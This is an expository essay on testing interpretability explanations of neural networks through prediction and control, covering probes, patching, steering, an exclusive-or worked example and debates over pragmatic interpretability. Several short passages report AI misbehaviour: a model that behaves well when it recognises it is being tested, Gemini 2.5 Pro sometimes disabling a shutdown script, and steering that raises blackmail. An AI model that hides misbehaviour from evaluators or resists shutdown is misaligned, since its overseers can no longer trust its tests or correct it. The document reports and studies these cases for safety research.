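# Judging explanations of neural networks by what they predict and control at the inputs and outputs

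## What it means to test an explanation at the inputs and outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixels of a photograph, or a sentence in numerical form. The output might be the probability that the photograph shows a dog, or a score for every word that could come next. The network computes many intermediate numbers along the way. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but no engineer decides what the intermediate numbers should stand for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks have learned, try to describe these intermediate numbers in terms people can follow. They may conclude, for example, that one part of the network detects curves and another responds to sentences in the past tense.

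Such descriptions are easy to write but hard to check. One way to check a description is to see whether it helps someone predict or change how the network's outputs respond to its inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A description can fail this test, though researchers dispute whether it is the right standard.

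### Parts and tools

A unit is any internal part that someone singles out for description. The most familiar kind is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, very often max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the easy case of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Raising or lowering that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things.

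Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also work with directions. A direction is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, treated as a single quantity, much as a school combines coursework and exam marks into one grade. A neuron or direction that seems to stand for one property, such as blueness or the refusal of a request, is called a feature.

To find many features at once, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the training loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where x is the original activations, x̂ is the reconstructed activations and f is the strengths of the features. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises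 using many features at once, with λ setting how heavily.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the network uses it. If the network doesn't, removing the information from the activations won't change the output.

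Other tools interfere with the network while it runs. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero, so the researcher can see how the output changes. Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a language model is completing "the capital of France is", and a researcher copies in activations from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied part carries something that differs between the two sentences. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it need not carry what the inputs share, which here includes the fact that the answer is a city. Cirillo and colleagues tried patching on a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced one early module's activations with those it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum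 cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change its answer.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or amplifying one already there, to change the output. For example, a researcher might add the "blue" direction to a chatbot's activations in the hope that it will write about the sea and the sky.

### Four questions to put to a description

A symbolic description is an account of an internal part in words, rules, a program or an equation over discrete elements, that is, over things one can name, count or mark as true or false. "This neuron is active when the text mentions a year" is an example. Activations themselves vary continuously, so a description of this kind nearly always leaves something out, and the practical issue is whether the omission matters. Four questions help to settle it:

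- Does the description foretell when the unit is active?
- Does it foretell what happens to the output when someone changes the unit?
- Does it let someone produce an output they want?
- Can it stand in for the unit without changing how the network behaves?

Sharkey and colleagues list checks of all these kinds and others, such as explaining a network's odd failures. Predicting a unit's activity concerns the path from the input to the unit, while the other questions concern the path from the unit to the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats the two paths as separate problems that may need different methods, and says an ideal explanation would describe both, possibly in different words.

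### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or is the rule "one or the other, but not both". Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute it. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, such a neuron can only draw a straight line through the possible inputs, and no straight line separates the cases that should give 1 from the cases that should give 0. Two hidden units are enough to get round the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2016 textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* contains this solution, where x1 and x2 are the inputs and each is either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

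h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The table gives the activations and output for every possible input. Its last two columns show the output after two changes to the network.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output y | Output with "either input is on" in place of h1 | Output with h2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
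| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The label "either input is on", where "either" includes both, perfectly predicts whether h1 is active. The unit is above zero at the three inputs where the label is true and at zero where it is false. The label would therefore pass a test that checked only whether descriptions predict activity.

If we replace h1 with the label, using 1 for true and 0 for false, three of the four outputs stay the same, but the output at (1,1) becomes 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0. This happens because the output depends on the size of h1, which is 2 at (1,1), as well as on whether h1 is positive. No other value for "true" would fix this, because the output is correct at (0,1) only if that value is 1 and at (1,1) only if it is 2. The label "number of inputs on" takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are exactly the activations of h1, so replacing h1 with it changes none of the outputs.

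A small change to the network would have hidden the error. Jurafsky and Martin draw a version in which the output also passes through max(0, z). This turns the −1 into 0, the right answer, so "either input is on" passes the substitution test on all four inputs. A description that passes the test can therefore still contain an error, as long as the error does not reach the output.

An explanation can be tested by predicting the effect of a change, such as removing h2, the unit labeled "both on". The label is true only at (1,1), so removing the unit should leave the other three outputs unchanged. The network subtracts twice h2, so the output at (1,1) should rise by 2, and it does, from 0 to 2. This prediction requires both the label, to identify which output changes, and the weight of −2, to determine by how much. The result also bears on h1. Someone who thought the network computed "either"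 minus "both" would expect removing "both" to leave "either", with an output of 1 at (1,1). The actual output of 2 shows that h1 counts the inputs that are on.

The label "either input is on" has more mixed results when used for steering. To get an output of 1 at (0,0), someone following the label would set h1 to 1, as though an input were on, and that works. To get 0 at (0,1) or (1,0), they would set h1 to 0, which also works. To turn the output from 0 to 1 at (1,1), they would have only 0 and 1 to try for h1, and these give −2 and −1. Setting h2 to one half works, although no combination of on and off inputs gives h2 that value. This move is obvious from a description of what h2 does to the output, "takes away twice its value", but not from a description of what switches h2 on. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) likewise recommends that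 descriptions meant for steering language models centre on outputs.

The steering successes are also weaker evidence for the label than they look, because raising h1 by 1 raises the output by 1 whatever the unit is called. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues more generally that interventions mainly identify the inputs or neurons a model relies on, and do not evaluate whether a neuron's label fits it.

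A probe can mislead in another way on the same network. The rule "h1 is above 1.5" detects "both on" without error, so a researcher might infer that h1 stores that fact. The researcher might then lower h1 from 2 to 1 at (1,1) to make the network behave as if one input were on. The output should then be 1, the exclusive-or of one input on, but it would be −1 because the other unit still has its activation for both inputs on, which lowers the output.

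"Either input is on" exactly describes the direction h1 − h2, whose values at the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The mistake was to apply that label to a single neuron. We can rewrite the output as (h1 − h2) − h2, which is "either" minus "both", and replacing the two quantities with their labels does not change the output.

These verdicts hold only for inputs of 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the network gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and an output of 1. If any input above zero counts as on, the label "number of inputs on" has the value 2, and substituting it for h1 changes the output to 2. The label "sum of the inputs" has the value 1, so substituting it leaves the output unchanged. A description is always tested on some set of inputs, and nobody can try every input to a large network. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that training would not usually arrive at clean whole-number weights like these.

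### The same split in a language model

Even outside toy examples, a description can pass one test and fail another. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Each description had already done well on a prediction test, in which GPT-4 guessed the neuron's activations from the description and its guesses had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real ones.

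Huang and colleagues then wrote new sentences around words that each description covered, and searched a large body of text for sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons responded in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they should, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases where the neurons responded. They also used patching, on tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is", to test whether swapping a neuron's activation between prompts changed the answer as its description implied. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal roles the descriptions implied.

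The original scores were high because the test inputs were undemanding. GPT-4 guessed each neuron's activity on ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". That error would show only on an excerpt containing "2001". If one excerpt in ten thousand contains it, the five random excerpts have about a one in two thousand chance of exposing the error. Huang and colleagues caught such errors by listing 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and testing the neuron on sentences containing them.

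Barez and colleagues require both properties in their definition of a feature, so its activation must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Researchers have collected evidence on each of the four questions in networks far larger than the exclusive-or example. Some measure how well descriptions predict a unit's activity and its effects. Others steer models and compare the results with simpler methods, such as prompting for the wanted behaviour. They have found cases where the direction that best reveals a behaviour is a poor means of changing it. Substitution experiments replace part of a network with a program, a rule or a set of features and measure how much of the network's behaviour is preserved. Evidence also comes from practical work, where a description has to help people edit models or audit them for hidden faults.

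## Arguments over whether symbolic descriptions are worth having

A description of part of a network may be true but of little use, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some value a description only for what it lets people do with a model, and would drop it if another method did the same job with fewer resources. Others expect understanding to help in situations that nobody has tested yet. Still others doubt that words or rules can adequately describe a large network.

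### Control as the standard

If a feature stands for politeness, turning it up should make a model's text more polite. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, treat this kind of intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability. They object that researchers design most methods only to explain models or only to control them. They measure how often an intervention succeeds and how much coherence the text loses. Interventions on the model's internals often damaged the text and did worse than prompting the model.

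*ObserverBench* (2026) extends the idea to decisions by testing whether an estimate of what an internal part does is good enough to act on. For example, a readout that uses fewer features may be easier to understand, but the benchmark measures whether it improves the action that a fixed policy chooses.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call work actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade work on how precisely it specifies the action and how good the evidence is that the action works. They also argue that interpretability methods should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples), not only with one another. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one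 reviewer who flagged the work as insufficiently actionable.

The most prominent group to change its approach is the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a practical goal, such as catching a model that lies, and looks for a "proxy task" that it can measure on today's models and that would give real evidence of progress towards the goal. It then tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve the model's internals. Neel Nanda, who presented the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, attributed it partly to a few influential case studies.

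One of the team's examples is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct a model's activations, but in hindsight they could not say what a smaller but still sizeable error meant. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

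In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough.

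Researchers can meet the control standard without looking inside the model. They can cover parts of a photograph one at a time, or change a word in a prompt, and watch the output. These black-box methods work on any system with inputs and outputs. Google DeepMind used one when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

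Black-box methods are weakest where a network has more than one way of reaching an answer. An image classifier might recognise boats by the surrounding water when there is any, and by the hull otherwise. Covering parts of a photograph taken at sea would reveal only the reliance on water. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. A photograph of a boat on a trailer would expose such a difference between boat classifiers without any look inside, but a description of the internals can give a reason to try that photograph.

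### What a successful intervention shows

Philosophy of science has a related standard in James Woodward's interventionist account, on which an explanation lets us say what would have happened had things been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. In the exclusive-or network, the label "both on" and the weight of −2 explain the output at (1,1), because from them we can work out that the output would be 2 without that unit.

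Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw on this tradition in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that a way of dividing a network into parts is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that researchers should not search for the one true division. Biologists likewise study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level. The best division for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. They also argue that studying a network's insides is not sharply distinct from studying its behaviour, since nobody can say what a part contributes without looking at what the whole system does.

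Woodward's standard requires more than successful steering, because someone may know how to push an output in one direction without being able to say what would happen under other changes. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim. Suppose a chatbot refuses some requests. Let y be 1 if it refuses and 0 if it complies, and let h be its activations at one layer.

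- **Association:** p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Knowing the activations helps to predict refusal. This supports the claim that a probe can read refusal from this layer.
- **Intervention:** p(y | do(h := h′)) differs from p(y). Here "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h′ instead of waiting for them to occur. This supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested.
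- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the chatbot wrongly complied, setting h to h′ would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that one run.

Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Steering is an intervention, so it shows that a direction is what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle", but not that the model uses the direction to represent refusal. The direction may mix several concepts or push the model into a state it would never reach without steering.

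In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could suggest more than the methods had established. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels, but other readers may take those verbs more loosely. The count is therefore better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false results, and Joshi and colleagues interpret it the same way.

They reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task tells us about other situations only if it rules out rival explanations that would also produce success on the task but lead to failure on the real goal. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will distinguish them, but looking at them or weighing them won't. A set of tests may likewise leave out the one that matters. They argue that classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features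 were disappointing because the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new data.

Google DeepMind concedes much of this, noting that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception. The team proposes to keep testing on different data and to replace any proxy task that no longer measures progress toward the goal. Joshi and colleagues want to know in advance which assumption could fail. Mathematical guarantees can provide that knowledge, but they depend on conditions, such as enough variety in the data, that may not hold in a deployed model. Repeated testing is easier to do now, but it finds a failure only after someone tries an input that causes it.

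### Inputs nobody has tried

The main argument for symbolic descriptions is that a network can have too many possible combinations of inputs to check one by one. The exclusive-or network has only four. A network with 100 inputs, each on or off, would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and checking a billion of them a second would take some 40 trillion years. But a programmer who reads the instruction "output 1 if an odd number of inputs are on" can work out the output for any of them.

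Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), proposes to understand neural networks the way we understand computer programs. A program's code is a "non-exponential description" of its behaviour over a vast range of inputs, and a network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. But the weights are hard to read, because a weight means nothing to someone who doesn't know what the activations on either side of it stand for, just as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Olah therefore regards splitting activations into separately understandable parts as arguably the central task of the field.

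The analogy fails in one respect, because a programmer can rely on the computer to do exactly what the code says, whereas a researcher's description of a neuron is a guess about what the weights do. The guess can be wrong, as it often was for the GPT-2 XL neurons that Huang and colleagues tested. A description predicts what the neuron will do on inputs nobody has tried, but people have reason to trust those predictions only if the description has survived tests on other inputs that could have proved it wrong.

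Complete descriptions are also hard to get. Google DeepMind points out that sparse autoencoders still leave significant errors, and that networks can compensate when someone removes a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. It calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the pragmatic turn, answers that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks compute. It compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs. Without one, they have to print out values and rerun the program for each new guess. Understanding the mechanism helps most when outward behaviour cannot separate two hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is secretly scheming against its developers.

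Another worry is that practical tests will distract researchers from asking what they have learned about the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes gains in understanding from gains on a chosen measure. It argues that researchers who aim for both must do the extra work of studying internals while competing with simpler methods that skip it, so the projects that survive will be those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they improve understanding. The post's example is NLA, a method in which one language model puts another's activations into words. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the explanation may describe something that isn't there.

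Google DeepMind researchers answer that a task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. In another, a researcher predicts the smallest change to a prompt that will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team also wants findings to be supported by evidence that isn't purely in interpretability's own terms. For example, a feature that seems to represent being tested is weaker evidence than a direction, built from prompts about testing, that makes a model blackmail people more often.

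This only partly answers the objection, because someone might uncover a hidden goal by clever questioning and learn nothing about the mechanism behind it. The answer is more convincing when a prediction depends on the description. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. A researcher would have little reason to expect that without the description.

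Some critics object to asking for practical results so early. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responds to Nanda's post with the story of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful results. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* imagines Newton or Darwin having to forecast the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another commenter replies that most progress comes through modest steps.

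Orgad and colleagues' own examples give Bau some support. In 2021 and 2022 researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it last time. That work later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. Orgad and colleagues do not ask every project to be useful at once, so their position is closer to Bau's than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind is stricter, and recommends setting a time limit for exploration, then looking for a proxy task and moving on if there isn't one. The team aims for two weeks but accepts that the right length will vary.

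### Whether symbols come with meanings

People tend to regard logic, decision trees and causal diagrams as readable and neural networks as unreadable, but much of the difference may lie in the labels. For example, a causal diagram might show that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and that either of these can wet the pavement. If we replace "season", "rain" and the other names with random strings, every calculation gives the same result, but a reader can no longer tell what the diagram is about. The parts of a neural network have no names to begin with, and a researcher has to do the same work to find out what they stand for as with the relabelled diagram.

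Names can also mislead. If the node called "rain" really tracked cloud cover, the name would hide the mistake. In the exclusive-or network, the label "either input is on" hid the fact that h1 was counting how many inputs were on, which was visible only in its activations.

Defenders of symbolic models reply that in a model people build by hand, anyone can check what the names refer to. The season, for example, comes from a calendar, and the sprinkler reading comes from a sensor on the valve. They add that a reader can follow a decision tree, or recognise a sorting routine in code, without knowing what the variables mean. They also argue that people can find faults in a rule by reading it. Someone who learns that a program finds trees by looking for green pixels can foresee that it will miss bare trees in winter.

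The green-pixel rule also supports the other side, since "tree detector" is the wrong name for it. Symbolic form can help people follow the steps, but it doesn't make the names fit the world. It also helps less as the description gets larger. If a computer learned a causal diagram with a billion nodes from data, nobody would have named the nodes and nobody could survey the connections. People do manage to work with huge programs, such as game engines, but the programmers chose names and divisions as they wrote them.

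Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron or a word, from its content, which is what it represents. Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, and so conflate the question of what a model represents with the question of which part represents it. On many philosophical accounts, a part has content only if the system uses it in a suitable way. Olah similarly holds that a variable gets its meaning from how the program uses it.

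In early studies of whether language models have beliefs, researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and took the probes' outputs to show what the model believed. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes often detected properties that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. Marks and Tegmark then collected better data, found a direction in the models' activations that separated true statements from false ones, and shifted activations along it. This made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting the other way made them treat true statements as false. Both the statements that activate the direction and its effect on the models' answers support calling it "truth". The name of a node in a decision tree needs the same two kinds of support, unless the tree's designer has already supplied them.

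### Short descriptions and rare cases

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues against short explanations of models. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that people can hold in mind fills about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller one. Much of a network's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, so a short explanation will leave out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

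The article supports this by citing past failures. In a 2021 study, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT had a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of units involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those units accounted for less of the model's performance.

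AI Frontiers recommends studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. Researchers would look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, and adjust those patterns. They would not have to explain every part of a network, but they would still have to check whether a short label holds on unusual inputs, because "honesty" can leave out rare cases as easily as a label on a neuron can. Williams and colleagues add that a mechanism need not consist of the smallest parts, so researchers can look for mechanisms without starting from single neurons.

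Olah expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program, but notes that people often do understand very large programs. A full account might then be as long as a manual. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that such an account would amount to human understanding, because AI systems take in more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. A more modest aim would be for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time.

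*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, discusses how much of a network an explanation has to cover. One speaker proposes a scale on which a crude model based only on the frequencies of words or word pairs scores 0% and GPT-4 scores 100%. By a rough calculation, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 scores about 98%. An explanation that accounts for 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover nothing that sets GPT-4 apart from weaker models, and any new dangers could lie entirely in the unexplained 10%. The speaker suggests a threshold of about 99% for large models.

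The other speaker doubts that the percentage measures the right thing. The differences that matter for safety may be in a few cases where the larger model succeeds and the smaller one fails, and explaining those could be enough. Replacing part of a network with an explanation also disturbs the rest, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance. The speaker accepts, though, that proving a model safe by listing all its features and finding none for deception would require a percentage of about 99.9%.

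That concession suggests that how much detail an account needs depends on the claim it supports. An incomplete account can establish that some part of a model helps produce refusals, and a few experiments can check this. But a claim that a model contains nothing dangerous is reliable only to the extent that the account covers rare cases.

### Criteria proposed in 2026

Two papers from 2026 try to set standards that any description should meet, whatever its purpose. Lee and colleagues propose that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

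A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. Pictures that only redescribe behaviour, such as a heat map of the words a model attends to, are not falsifiable when nobody says what result would count against them. A claim about a feature is also not falsifiable if the researcher can explain away any outcome of changing that feature.

A finding is reproducible if it holds when someone repeats the work or changes the data, which rules out features that appear only under particular conditions. In one study, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on chat conversations and found a feature for refusal, but the feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text.

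A predictive claim is about what will happen in new circumstances. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors, and in which every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish might respond to doctors or to men, and the training data cannot settle which. Only the doctor reading would be evidence of bias. The two readings predict different activations for a sentence about a woman doctor, so such a sentence could distinguish them. Requiring explanations to make predictions rules out choosing between such readings merely because one sounds more natural.

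Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common types of method meets all three standards. One type, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts concepts named by experts, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
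| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The "yes" for probes seems too generous, because truth probes often failed on data unlike their training examples. Any verdict on a whole type of method is also imprecise, because one probe may support a claim that other probes do not.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how researchers move from evidence to conclusions. It sets out five principles, plus a more basic one about measurement, and takes many of its examples from neuroscience, where researchers met the same problems earlier.

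| Principle | Inference it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results depend on how one measures | "This method found a structure, so the structure is the mechanism" | Patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output |
| The kind of part to study is a hypothesis | "Some neurons are selective, so single neurons do the work" | Activity in the prefrontal cortex still reveals what task is under way when researchers exclude the selective neurons |
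| Information may be present but unused | "We can read it, so the system uses it" | Researchers can read an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it |
| Having an effect differs from having a role | "Removing this part disrupts the behaviour, so producing the behaviour is its job" | Silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but they recover after permanent damage to it |
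| Roles differ from organisation | "We know what each part does, so we know how they work together" | Two halves of a mouse's motor cortex can each sustain a planned movement |
| Look for what stays constant | "These particular parts are the mechanism" | Language models can keep much the same algorithm while the parts that carry it out change |

The mouse experiment suggests how much tests at the inputs and outputs can reveal. While the mice waited to make a movement, researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, and activity there soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

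A similar experiment on a neural network could detect the redundancy from outputs alone, because removing either of two parts would leave the answer unchanged, while removing both would change it. But a researcher would have to measure the activations in between to learn whether the remaining part had restored the removed one or had produced the answer itself.

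## Reference frames for saying what an internal unit does

Any description of a unit is relative to something else, and a reference frame is the choice of what that is. In the exclusive-or network, "both on" describes h2 relative to the inputs and "takes away twice its value" describes it relative to the output. Nothing in the network makes either description the unit's real role. A reference frame also has to specify how much of the network counts as the unit, since a description that fits two neurons together may be wrong for each alone.

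### A box of any size

The most flexible frame comes from *What's in the box*, an essay that Joshua Clancy posted on the Alignment Forum between late 2023 and May 2024. Its basic unit is the "inout", any set of adjustable numbers in a network that takes in an input and produces an output. Clancy compares it to a movable, resizable box. Boxes can sit inside other boxes, and a box can hold the whole network, a layer, a neuron or even part of a neuron. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might respond to cars through some of its weights and to cats' legs through others, and each set of weights would be its own inout. In the exclusive-or network, the label "either input is on" belongs to a box around both hidden units, not one around h1 alone.

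Clancy defines the value of an inout by its effect on the whole network. Training relies on a measurement, usually the loss function, which compares the network's output with a target and returns a score. An inout's value depends on how a change in its own input-output mapping would change the network's mapping, and therefore the score. The definition is theoretical and not meant for practical measurement, but we can work out an example in a network with only four possible inputs. Replacing h1 with the label "either input is on" changes only the output at (1,1), which becomes −1. If the score counts outputs that are exactly right, it drops from four to three. If it counts outputs on the correct side of one half, it stays at four. How much h1's exact values matter therefore depends on how one scores the network.

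On this account, a useful box must lie on a path from the network's inputs to its outputs. The signals it receives must let it detect some condition in the network's input, and its own output must have a useful effect on the network's output. A probe examines only the box's relation to the network's input.

### Where inputs give way to outputs

Every useful unit can be described by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output, but one description is often much simpler than the other. Clancy gives the example of an early neuron in an image network that responds to curves. Describing it by its effect on the final output would take a complicated set of conditions. In a network that produces images, a late neuron might make a curve appear in a certain place. "Draws a curve here" is a much shorter description of that neuron than a list of 60,000 inputs that activate it.

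Clancy concludes that a trained network without loops has a "signifier divide". Units before the divide are best described in terms of the network's inputs, and units after it in terms of its outputs. A second argument for the divide is that networks benefit from reusing behaviours. An animal may need to run in twenty unrelated situations, and learning to run separately for each would be wasteful. If all twenty activate one unit that sets off running, "run" is a better name for that unit than a list of the situations.

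The divide may be sharp, as in a toy robot with the rule "if something big is moving, run away", or gradual over many layers. Its position also depends on the task. A classifier has hardly any output side, because its output describes its input. In a network that turns random noise into pictures, the input side is almost absent because the noise means nothing.

Clancy uses the word "niche" for a kind of value that a unit can provide. Units in the recognition niche represent something in the input, such as a face, and units in the response niche represent something in the output, such as running. Units in the prescription niche connect the two, for example by turning "something big is moving" into "run".

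The essay also predicts what kinds of neuron should appear where. A "detector" has many weak inputs that tend to occur together, and only certain combinations activate it, so it is active less often than its inputs. A "trigger" has strong inputs that occur in different situations. Any one of them is enough to activate it, so it is active more often than its inputs. A "fluid" neuron varies continuously with its inputs. In the exclusive-or network, h2 is roughly a detector and h1 is roughly a trigger. Each input is on in two of the four cases, while h2 is active in one and h1 in three.

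Clancy expects detectors to be more common on the input side and much rarer at the divide, where a cluster of triggers should mark the start of the output side. Another cluster of triggers, nearer the input, should make the network insensitive to irrelevant variation, such as which way a dog is facing. Any detectors after the divide should respond to combinations of intended outputs and either suppress some of them or add to them.

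The essay presents no data, and Clancy says that testing the predictions would require software that does not yet exist. A tester would also have to choose the thresholds above which an input counts as strong and a neuron counts as active. Clancy thinks the signifier divide is the deduction most likely to have problems, and expects that a single neuron will often fill several niches.

A test of the divide would also need a way to measure which of two descriptions is simpler, because "best described" depends on simplicity. For h2, "both on" and "takes away twice its value" are about equally short, so comparing their lengths doesn't place the unit on either side.

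The framework also cannot by itself determine how to divide a network's parameters into niches. Any group of parameters that affects the score has some value, and the way to increase that value is the adjustment that training already computes for each parameter. Dividing the network by these adjustments would give as many niches as there are parameters. Clancy accepts that people have to choose the divisions, as biologists did when they defined a species by whether its members can reproduce with each other, a definition that is useful even though horses and donkeys are an exception.

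### Measuring both sides

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, described each hidden unit by a list of correlations between its activation and each of the network's inputs, then each of its outputs, computed over a whole dataset. For a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 14 by 14 pixels, each unit has 196 input correlations and 10 output correlations. Earlier methods had measured how strongly a unit was related to an input or output, but not whether the relation was positive or negative.

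Watanabe then grouped units with similar lists. In the digit network, one group was more active when pixels in the shape of a 6 were black and pixels in the shape of a 7 were white. Its activity correlated positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7, which matched its relation to the inputs. Another group drew on the region that a 9 would cover but was related mainly to the output for 2, so someone who looked only at the inputs might have wrongly called it a nine detector.

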